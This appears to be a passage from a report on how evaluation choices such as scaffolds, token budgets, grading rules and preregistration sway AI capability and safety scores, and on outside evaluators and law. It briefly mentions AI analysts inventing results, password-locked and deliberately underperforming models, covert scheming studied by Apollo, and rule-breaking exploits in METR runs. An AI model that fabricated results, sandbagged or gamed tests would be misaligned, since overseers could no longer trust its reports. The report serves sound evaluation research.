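In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern showed how much evaluation choices alone can change a result. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance, then measured whether each model's errors fell equally on different racial groups. Their fairness score runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair).

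They evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. The evaluations differed in how they grouped people by race, whether they left out some small groups, and which part of the population they tested on. For 94.5% of the models, the gap between the best and worst fairness scores was at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

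Capability scores probably wouldn't vary this much. When racial groups are kept separate, the fairness score is based on the largest gap between any two of them, and some groups were so small that a few people could produce an extreme result. Simson and colleagues also included the option of leaving small groups out of the test, which they strongly advise against. But the study shows that someone could make an unfair model look fair without changing it.

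The study also shows why it helps to test choices in combination. When Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions about how to build the models, the method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variance in fairness. The cutoff for a positive prediction explained only 8.1% alone, but its interaction with the splitting method explained another 31.3%, so looking only at the cutoff's average effect would badly underestimate its importance.

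The testing choice that matters most in one test may not matter most in another. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, had six language models answer political surveys in place of people, and varied the model, the wording and other features of the prompt. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two topics, the choice of model mattered most. A developer therefore can't assume that the token budget will matter most in a biology test just because it did in a cyber test.

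### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the closest existing study to a multiverse analysis of a dangerous-capability evaluation, although none of its tests measured a dangerous capability. It covers 60,112 scored responses from six leading models as of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests).

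Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a critic step that reviewed the first answer, and map-reduce. Map-reduce split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

Much of the drop with map-reduce may have come from a change in the questions. Most of them were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split one up, it usually left the answer options out of the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness and retested five models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the models and none for Llama 4. An evaluator who hadn't looked inside the scaffold could easily have concluded that map-reduce made the models themselves much less safe.

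In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models scored higher on safety when the questions were open-ended, by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. The format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% on multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.6 won by 75% to 60% on open-ended ones. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect grading as well as format.

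On MMLU, a general knowledge test that Gringras included for comparison, using open-ended questions lowered the score by 9.2 points. This result is probably a better guide to dangerous-capability tests than the safety results are, because dangerous-capability tests, like MMLU, score models on knowing the right answer.

Some of the study's findings depended on the grading method. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras used an LLM judge instead, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be wrong or overstated. One result for DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

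The main specification curve has 18 specifications, which combine three selections of tests, three selections of models, and two ways of treating answers that the grading program couldn't read. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by between 27% and 49%. A wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of those 256, and the drop was statistically significant in 233.

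The result for the critic was much less stable. The critic slightly reduced safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the specifications on the wider curve. Readers of the main analysis alone wouldn't have known that the direction of this effect was in doubt.

Averages also hid large differences between models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A multiverse analysis that pools several models can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them, so a developer deciding on safeguards needs to analyse its own model separately.

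Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variance to the choice of test and only 0.5% to the scaffold. The scaffold's share is small despite a 7.3-point drop because it is a share of the variance in individual answers. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and answers vary so much that even a large change in the average explains little of the variance. The 60% share for budgets in the worked example refers to variation in average scores, so it isn't comparable to the 0.5%.

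Gringras listed 29 choices in advance and planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the study has only 384, and even the wider curve varies only nine choices. The 18 specifications on the main curve differ only in which results they include and how they treat unreadable answers, so they don't measure how the scores would change with a different prompt or token budget. The scaffolds were also basic. In ReAct, for example, the model had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the question, but no web browser or command line.

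The study also has a conflict of interest, which Gringras discusses at length. Opus 4.6 helped build most of the study's software and was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

Gringras did not test hacking or weapons-related abilities because the results could reveal new methods of attack, but calls extending the approach to such risks the highest priority for further work. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much testing choices change dangerous-capability scores, though it is good evidence that they can change or reverse conclusions about a model.

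### Why the median and the maximum both mislead

A developer who wanted a single number from the worked example might report the median, 27%, which is below the threshold, or the maximum, 44%, which is well above it.

The median depends heavily on which options the team included. Without the 2-million-token budget, the median of the remaining 16 specifications is 31%, which is above the threshold. Without the 50-million-token budget, it is 23%. The median also doesn't correspond to any particular attacker, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Criminals who can afford a large budget and a good scaffold will use them, so the model's poor results without them are irrelevant to the risk from those criminals.

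The share of specifications above the threshold has the same weakness. The 42% figure is not the probability that the model is dangerous. Short and colleagues explain that every result from a defensible specification is a possible answer, and that a result isn't more likely to be correct because more specifications produce it. If the team had added five slightly different versions of the basic prompt, it would have got many more low scores without learning anything new about the model.

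The maximum success rate is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and one genuine success under any specification proves that the model can do the task. But the highest of many success rates is partly due to luck, which matters when the developer compares it with a threshold.

Suppose that 24 specifications are equally good, with a true success rate of 25%, and that each gets an independent result on 50 tasks. In general, if there are *n* such specifications with a true success rate *p*, and each attempts *m* tasks, then

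$$\text{expected best score} \approx p + c_n\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The square root is the standard error of one score, here 6.1 points. The multiplier *c<sub>n</sub>* is the average distance, in standard errors, between the true rate and the best of *n* scores. For 24 specifications it is about 1.95, so the best score will average around 37%, about 12 points too high. A single specification would reach a 30% threshold by luck about a quarter of the time, but the best of 24 would reach it more than 99% of the time.

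The inflation is smaller when all the specifications use the same tasks, as they normally would, because some tasks are easy or impossible under every specification. Say the model always solves 5 of the 50 tasks, never solves 30, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 15. Its true success rate is still 25%, but luck affects only those 15 tasks, and the expected inflation falls to about 7 points.

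To correct for it, the team can choose the best specification on one set of tasks and test it on another, as METR does with its dev set. On average, a specification that won by luck will fall back to 25% on the held-out tasks, while one that is really better will keep its advantage. The held-out tasks stop being a fair test if the team keeps returning to them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites theoretical work by Dwork and colleagues (2015) showing that repeatedly consulting the same data can lead to overfitting even when every step looks sound.

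Testing on held-out tasks doesn't correct a score inflated by biased measurement. Short and colleagues warn against ranking specifications by effect size, because bias can also make an effect larger. In the worked example, 6 of the 44 points come from lenient grading. A larger budget, a better scaffold and a better prompt all help the model do more, so the team can reasonably look for the best combination of them. Lenient grading only changes what the team counts as a success. The team should choose the grading rule that fits the threat scenario, or report results under both rules, rather than pick whichever gives the higher score.

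### When specifications answer different questions

Rohrer and colleagues have used multiverse analysis or helped to develop it, but they doubt that it can settle substantive questions. One reason is that researchers often combine specifications that measure different things, so the results naturally differ. They cite a multiverse analysis in political science whose results varied enormously. When a critic, Auspurg, reanalysed it to estimate one clearly defined quantity, many of the specifications no longer made sense, and those specifications had produced most of the variation.

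The worked example is open to the same criticism. An attacker who uses 2 million tokens on a task poses a different threat from one who uses 50 million, so the 42% figure combines answers to different questions. Short and colleagues distinguish options that are merely defensible from options that are interchangeable for the purpose at hand, and all three token budgets belong in the first group.

The best reply is to define the attackers more precisely and analyse each one separately. A well-funded group would probably use 50 million tokens and tune both the scaffold and the prompt. The model then scores 38% or 44%, depending only on the choice of grading. An amateur with 2 million tokens, a general scaffold and a basic prompt would get 10% or 16%. Each attacker now has two specifications instead of 24, and both give results on the same side of the threshold. Most of the variation in the original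 multiverse came from uncertainty about the attacker, which a developer must address when it writes its threat scenario.

Real cases will rarely be this clear, because nobody knows exactly how much an attacker would spend or how skilled they would be. A team may still need to include several budgets for the same attacker, but it can leave out those the attacker would have no reason to use.

Mixing questions does less harm when the purpose is to criticise a result. Rohrer and colleagues accept specifications with different targets if researchers could plausibly have used any of them. An outsider who wants to know how much freedom a developer had to choose its result could therefore include all 24 specifications, and would find that the developer could have reported results ranging from 10% to 44%.

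### Who chooses the options

People who agree on the question can still disagree about which specifications to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two analyses of the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis in 2019 and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues objected to some of their choices and ran their own analysis in 2022, focusing on girls and social media. They found a substantial negative association.

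A developer could use this freedom to get the result it wanted. Suppose the team in the worked example adds budgets of 500,000 and one million tokens, and the model does no better than it did with 2 million. The multiverse grows from 24 specifications to 40, and the share above the threshold falls from 42% to 25%. The analysis would look more thorough even though the extra specifications add no useful information about a serious attacker.

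Rohrer and colleagues also worry that a large set of analyses can persuade readers simply because of its size. A critic may need some effort to find the flaw in one analysis, and can't realistically do that for hundreds. In the worst case, researchers may decide which specifications belong together based on whether the results suit them.

Some of this is preventable. Short and colleagues advise researchers to register the specifications in advance and justify every combination they leave out. If the developer also publishes the score for each specification, as in the table above, instead of only a single headline score, readers who think 2 million tokens is unrealistic can ignore that column and recalculate from the rest.

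But no procedure can produce a complete and neutral list of options. Rohrer and colleagues compare the multiverse to the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which leaves out many sources of error, such as faulty measurement, but is still a useful baseline. They regard the multiverse as a tool for reflection and criticism, and advise against "taking it too seriously". In a capability evaluation, a wide range of scores is therefore good evidence that the result depends on the choices, but a narrow range is weaker evidence that the result is reliable, since the team may have left out the choices that matter most.

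### What it would cost

The worked example's 24 specifications require only four sets of runs, one for each combination of scaffold and prompt. Grading doesn't affect what the model does, so the team can grade the same attempts in both ways. It can also give every attempt 50 million tokens and check whether the model had already succeeded after 2 million or 10 million, much as *Beyond Success Rate* did with its dollar limits. Checking at these earlier points doesn't work if the scaffold tells the model its budget, because the model may work differently when told it has only 2 million tokens.

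AISI's cyber tests with this budget cost about $10 an attempt on average. At that rate, four sets of 50 attempts would cost around $2,000, or $20,000 with ten attempts at each task. Staff time would probably cost more, because someone has to tune the scaffold and the prompt and then read transcripts from every set.

The amount of testing grows quickly as the team adds choices that need new runs. With ten such choices and two options for each, the full grid has 1,024 specifications. Testing one change at a time would take 11, but it could miss interactions between choices. For instance, if a tuned scaffold helped only on very long attempts, a team that tested it with a budget too small for such attempts would see no gain and might drop it.

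Running a random sample of the grid is a possible compromise. When Simson and colleagues used 1% of their 61,440 specifications, their estimates of the importance of each choice or combination had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample ranked the minor choices much less accurately, with an average correlation of 0.53. Since 1% of their grid was still more than 600 specifications, a team with a grid of 1,024 would need to run a much larger share, and its scores would be noisier.

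Some evaluations are too expensive to repeat this way. A trial that compares people with and without access to a model would need new participants for each version of the model or prompt. The developer could still re-analyse the existing results, for example by changing how it grades the plans or whether it reports a ratio or a difference.

### AI analysts

A multiverse can include only the options its designers think of, but AI agents could suggest others. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts a data set, a hypothesis to test and the exact quantity to estimate, and left all other decisions to them. The analysts produced 4,946 analyses across three data sets, and 3,303 of these analyses passed checks by a separate AI auditor. The analyses that passed often reached opposite conclusions.

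Human researchers had already famously disagreed about one of the data sets. In 2018, 29 teams used it to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. Organising that many teams can take months or years, so researchers rarely do it. AI analysts can produce a similar range of analyses at much lower cost.

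The results depended on how Bertran and colleagues worded the instructions. They told some analysts to be sceptical of the hypothesis and encouraged others to search for support. The difference was largest on data from METR's randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 66 percentage points higher among the most strongly encouraged analysts than among those told to be sceptical. On a data set about television news and political views, the difference was 34 points. Both figures cover only analyses that had passed the audit. A developer could therefore steer a multiverse towards a reassuring result through the instructions, and an audit of each analysis might find nothing wrong.

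AI analysts also make mistakes that are easy to miss. In early trials, some couldn't open the data files because of a technical fault, but wrote confident reports with invented results. Others repeated the published findings on the soccer data from memory. The auditor reads the full record of each analyst's work to catch such cases. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and found no major disagreements.

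*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to organise hundreds of AI-written analyses after the fact. Language models find the decisions in each analysis's code and group the alternatives together. This can reveal decisions that the written report never mentions and options that a list drawn up in advance would miss. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from the analyses by Bertran and colleagues didn't fit the categories prepared for them.

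People still have to decide which options are acceptable. ForkSCOPE's reviewing tool doesn't show them how each option would change the result, so they can't favor the options that give the answer they want. The same precaution would suit a capability evaluation, where staff could agree on grading and exclusion rules before seeing how each rule changes the score.

AI analysts could re-analyse saved transcripts from a capability evaluation in much the same way. They could try different grading rules, ways of handling broken tasks, or curves for estimating a time horizon, all without running the model again. They might also write new scaffolds and prompts, but each would need new runs. If the team reported only the best result, trying more specifications would inflate the reported score further. With 1,000 equally good specifications instead of 24, the expected inflation of a 25% score on 50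 tasks would rise from about 12 percentage points to about 20.

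## Ways to limit or expose the choices

A developer that lacks the resources for a full multiverse analysis can still describe the choices it made. This takes very little effort, but many developers leave out even basic facts. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the sources they checked omitted the token budget, the number of attempts, or both.

### Reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about its tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

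| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat scenario, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, any safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques |
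| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other testing conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, time for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting it partly and nothing otherwise. For example, it gets half a point for stating how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the report gets the full point only if it also gives the test's original length and explains how the developer chose the questions. Readers can then consider whether the developer chose unusually hard ones. All of this information has to be in one document, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's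 original paper doesn't count.

The criterion on scores covers the choice of threshold. For full credit, the developer must state which scores would suggest that the ability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after running the test. In an example McCaslin and colleagues wrote for the standard, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only minor evidence for that ability and would call for more testing.

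STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation it describes is highly flawed. For example, a developer could try several graders, report only the most reassuring one, and still describe that grader perfectly. The criterion about other testing conditions is the closest thing in STREAM to a request for a sensitivity analysis, which shows how a result changes when the choices behind it change. A developer that ignored this criterion would lose one point.

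The first version also applies only to benchmarks, so it doesn't fully cover trials with human participants, such as Anthropic's test of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard could be extended to cybersecurity fairly easily.

While drafting the standard, McCaslin and colleagues tried the scoring on several real reports and had five people score two of them. They used these trials to clarify the wording. The graded report they show is a stylised example, so it isn't evidence of how well any developer complies.

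Canada's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies to evaluations of all kinds. It comes from the federal innovation department, ISED, as part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, including what decision the test is meant to inform, the prompt and version of any LLM judge, how far people checked the judge's verdicts, and the evaluators' relationship with the model's developer.

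ISED calls for a confidence interval on almost every evaluation. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. But this interval reflects only which questions happened to be on the test. A poor scaffold would not widen it, and a reader could easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations for safety tests, which measure how likely a model is to contribute to harm rather than what it can do. Advice for one kind of test doesn't always apply to the other. Refusing a dangerous request is usually the right behavior in a safety test, but in a capability test a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

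### Planning before testing

A team has to make some choices before testing, because reporting standards can't stop it from adjusting them after seeing the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers, partly because elicitation methods had been inconsistent and often didn't transfer between models or tasks. Research cited by the institute suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

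Under the protocol, researchers first establish a baseline, so they can tell how much a new prompt or scaffold adds. They choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study to find problems early. They guard against data leakage, where information from the test set influences the choice of method. During the experiment, they fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. Afterwards, they report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so colleagues don't repeat the failures.

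Reporting failures matters because a success after two elicitation attempts means something different from one after fifty. But the protocol covers how AISI shares results internally, so outside readers benefit only if the institute or a developer publishes the same record.

A common objection to fixing a plan in advance is that good elicitation is exploratory. Nobody can list the right prompts before seeing how a model fails, and a team that stuck to its original prompt would get less out of the model than a patient attacker. AISI partly accepts this, since it treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" rather than fixed rules.

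The objection is right about prompts and scaffolds, but it doesn't apply to the grading rule, the threshold or the conditions for stopping. A team can commit to those and still search freely. The imaginary team with the 40 practice networks might register this plan:

- Spend at least 200 staff hours improving the prompt and scaffold on a separate set of development tasks.
- Read the transcripts of 50 randomly chosen attempts, whatever the score.
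- Count a break-in by an unintended route as a success only if the route would exist on a real network.
- Run the best version ten times on each of the 40 networks and compare pass@10 with the 40% threshold.

The team in the first section fixed one bug, got the score it expected and stopped looking. Under this plan, how much a team searches doesn't depend on whether the score looks right, so that team would have had a better chance of finding the second bug.

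Stopping rules are hard to write well, though. A team that stops once new ideas add less than two points would often be reacting to noise. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and makes one attempt at each of 40 development tasks, luck in those attempts can give the score a standard error of up to 7 points. With ten attempts per task, the standard error falls to at most 2.3 points, which is still above the two-point threshold. A rule based on lack of progress would also stop too early if an ability stays hidden until elicitation is nearly complete, as in the password-locked models that Le and colleagues studied. It is safer to set a minimum amount of effort based on what the attacker could spend, and to continue beyond that if the scores are still rising.

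A plan can also turn out to be wrong. If someone discovers a broken tool after 201 hours, the team should fix it, rerun the test and report both scores. Preregistration allows such changes and makes them visible. Starace, in an experiment on scaffolds, and Gringras, in a study of safety scores, both disclosed that they had departed from their plans, so readers can judge how much the departures matter.

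Outsiders also need a way to check that a preregistered plan wasn't changed after the fact. METR, for example, never saw the biology thresholds that OpenAI had registered internally for gpt-oss. A developer that wants to keep its plan private for now could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a word. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it matches. The developer could still register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so depositing a single plan with an outside body would be better.

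### Outside evaluators

An outside team can check some choices and make others differently. Anthropic argued for this in 2025, when it and OpenAI tested each other's models for bad behavior. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing the scenarios "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all. The same is true of capability tests. If two teams choose their scaffolds and prompts independently and get similar scores, the result is less likely to depend on one team's habits.

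Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked with limited access and little time. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. As late as October 2026, METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's August Risk Report using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither.

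Newer arrangements give evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions of certain sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

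OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave four organisations more limited assignments, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can run or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produced behavior its developers didn't intend | Checkpoints from that run, records of training and tests, and its own elicitation experiments |
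| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, with tools and compute for its own tests |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, with some of its own tools |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity, using its own software |

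None of these assignments covers the biology or hacking scores that feed into OpenAI's risk levels. Outside teams test those abilities through an older programme, in which OpenAI lets them apply their own methods to early versions of a model. For GPT-5, this covered areas such as laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. The new assessments could still be indirectly relevant to capability scores, for instance by finding a model that deliberately underperforms.

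The evaluators' freedom to publish also varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. The team can publish relevant information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

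Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

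OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx argues that talking with employees helps evaluators discover what they have missed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

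This limitation is serious for researcher degrees of freedom because the choices that most need checking, such as a scaffold the team tried and dropped, may not appear in any document. Someone who was there could mention the dropped scaffold in conversation, but a reviewer with only the final report would have no reason to ask about it.

### Why access doesn't settle the disagreement

METR's work at Anthropic has shown both the value and the limits of access. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress. In the private version of the report, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private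 data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR needed access to nonpublic evidence to know how close the estimate was to the threshold, and used that access to show that a small difference in how Anthropic summarised its evidence had a large effect on what the public understood. METR still couldn't prove whether the true acceleration was above or below two, and readers can't easily check either side's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

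Evaluators can also disagree when nothing is hidden. METR had the transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and still got three time horizons, depending on how it treated rule-breaking. More access could have revealed more cheating, but METR would still have had to decide whether an exploit should count as a success, which depends on the question the test is meant to answer.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it may be premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and when the methods aren't settled. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement is especially immature. Hacking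 tests are further along, but OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity still doesn't specify how many hardened systems a model has to break into.

Developers could make their safety claims more specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify particular safety claims. "The model is below our cyber threshold" is hard to refute. The imaginary developer could instead claim that no scaffold gets its model into more than 40% of the practice networks with 50 million tokens per task and ten attempts. An evaluator could then search for a counterexample, and a scaffold that reached 60% on fresh networks would be strong evidence against the claim. Failure to find one would be weaker evidence for the claim, and its strength would depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searched. The developer could still choose a claim that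 is easy to defend, such as one with an unrealistically low token budget, so outsiders also need a say in which claims to test.

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 third-party evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. The share that companies ignored may be lower, because some may have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, and outsiders can't distinguish those cases from ignored findings.

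### Legal requirements

The EU's AI Act is the law most directly concerned with elicitation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must at least match what realistic misusers could achieve, for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools and the compute available during a test, or by fine-tuning. This rules out some weak specifications, such as a two-million-token budget for a scenario involving a well-funded attacker.

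The code also requires rigorous evaluations, with internal validity (the result holds within the test), external validity (it also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. When developers define acceptable risk, they must include a safety margin for problems such as under-elicitation. The code doesn't require a multiverse analysis or a set of alternative specifications, but a developer might still need to vary its testing conditions to show that a result is valid, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to. The detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

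California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while enabling government bodies to verify their claims.

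SB 53 doesn't require independent audits or sensitivity analysis. A developer could test a model at one token budget, summarise the result accurately and comply, even if a larger budget would have put the model above a threshold. Compliance would be less clear if the developer had run the larger test and left it out, since an accurate summary of selected results can still mislead.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Since both laws build on SB 53, they probably also leave sensitivity analysis to the developer's discretion.

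Audits could help, depending on what auditors check. If a framework commits a developer to tests with two million tokens, an auditor who checks only whether the developer kept its commitments will approve tests that use that many. An auditor who can also ask whether two million tokens suits the threat scenario will have much more influence over the result.

### What openness costs

Developers have good reasons to withhold details that could be dangerous to publish, such as a question about how to modify a virus or a scaffold that doubles a model's success at hacking. ISED recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a description of the data and the method, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see sensitive material, and the developer would receive the full findings so it can fix problems. STREAM similarly lets a developer omit hazardous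 information without losing points if the developer confirms that an independent party has seen the information and that party provides a statement about it.

Publishing test questions can also ruin a test, because later models may be trained on them. ISED thinks evaluators have to hold back a large share of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, since developers can generate similar training material from whatever is public. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

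Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for some omissions than for others. A competitor could learn something useful from computing and training information, which Anthropic gives as examples of commercially sensitive material, but very little from how many attempts a developer excluded or whether it counted refusals as failures. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but requires them to describe the kind of information they removed and why.

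Deadlines are also a constraint. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. A developer short of time could start with analyses that need no new runs, such as applying other grading rules or exclusions. It could publish results from slower tests after release if it can still add safeguards then, which isn't possible for open-weight models.

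A developer can provide much of the benefit of a multiverse analysis without publishing any tasks. In the worked example from the previous section, the model attempts each of 50 tasks ten times under each of four combinations of scaffold and prompt, for a total of 2,000 attempts. The developer could publish a file with one row per attempt. Each row would contain a code for the task, the scaffold and the prompt, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first succeeded under the strict grading rule and under the lenient one.

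With that file, a reader could recalculate all 24 scores, replace pass@1 with pass@10, compute confidence intervals, or remove a suspicious task and see how the results change. The file would contain no exploits or biological protocols. If even a description of the best scaffold would help attackers, the developer could call it "Scaffold B" and let a government institute confirm what it was. The runs would cost around $20,000, so compute need not be a major obstacle.

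Attackers could still learn from the scores that the model is worth using, or that a large budget improves its results, so a developer might delay publication until its safeguards are in place. Readers also can't tell from the file whether the tasks were realistic or the grader was right, and a developer could leave out a fifth combination that scored higher. An outside body with access to the transcripts could check the grading, and a plan registered in advance would make a missing combination easy to spot.
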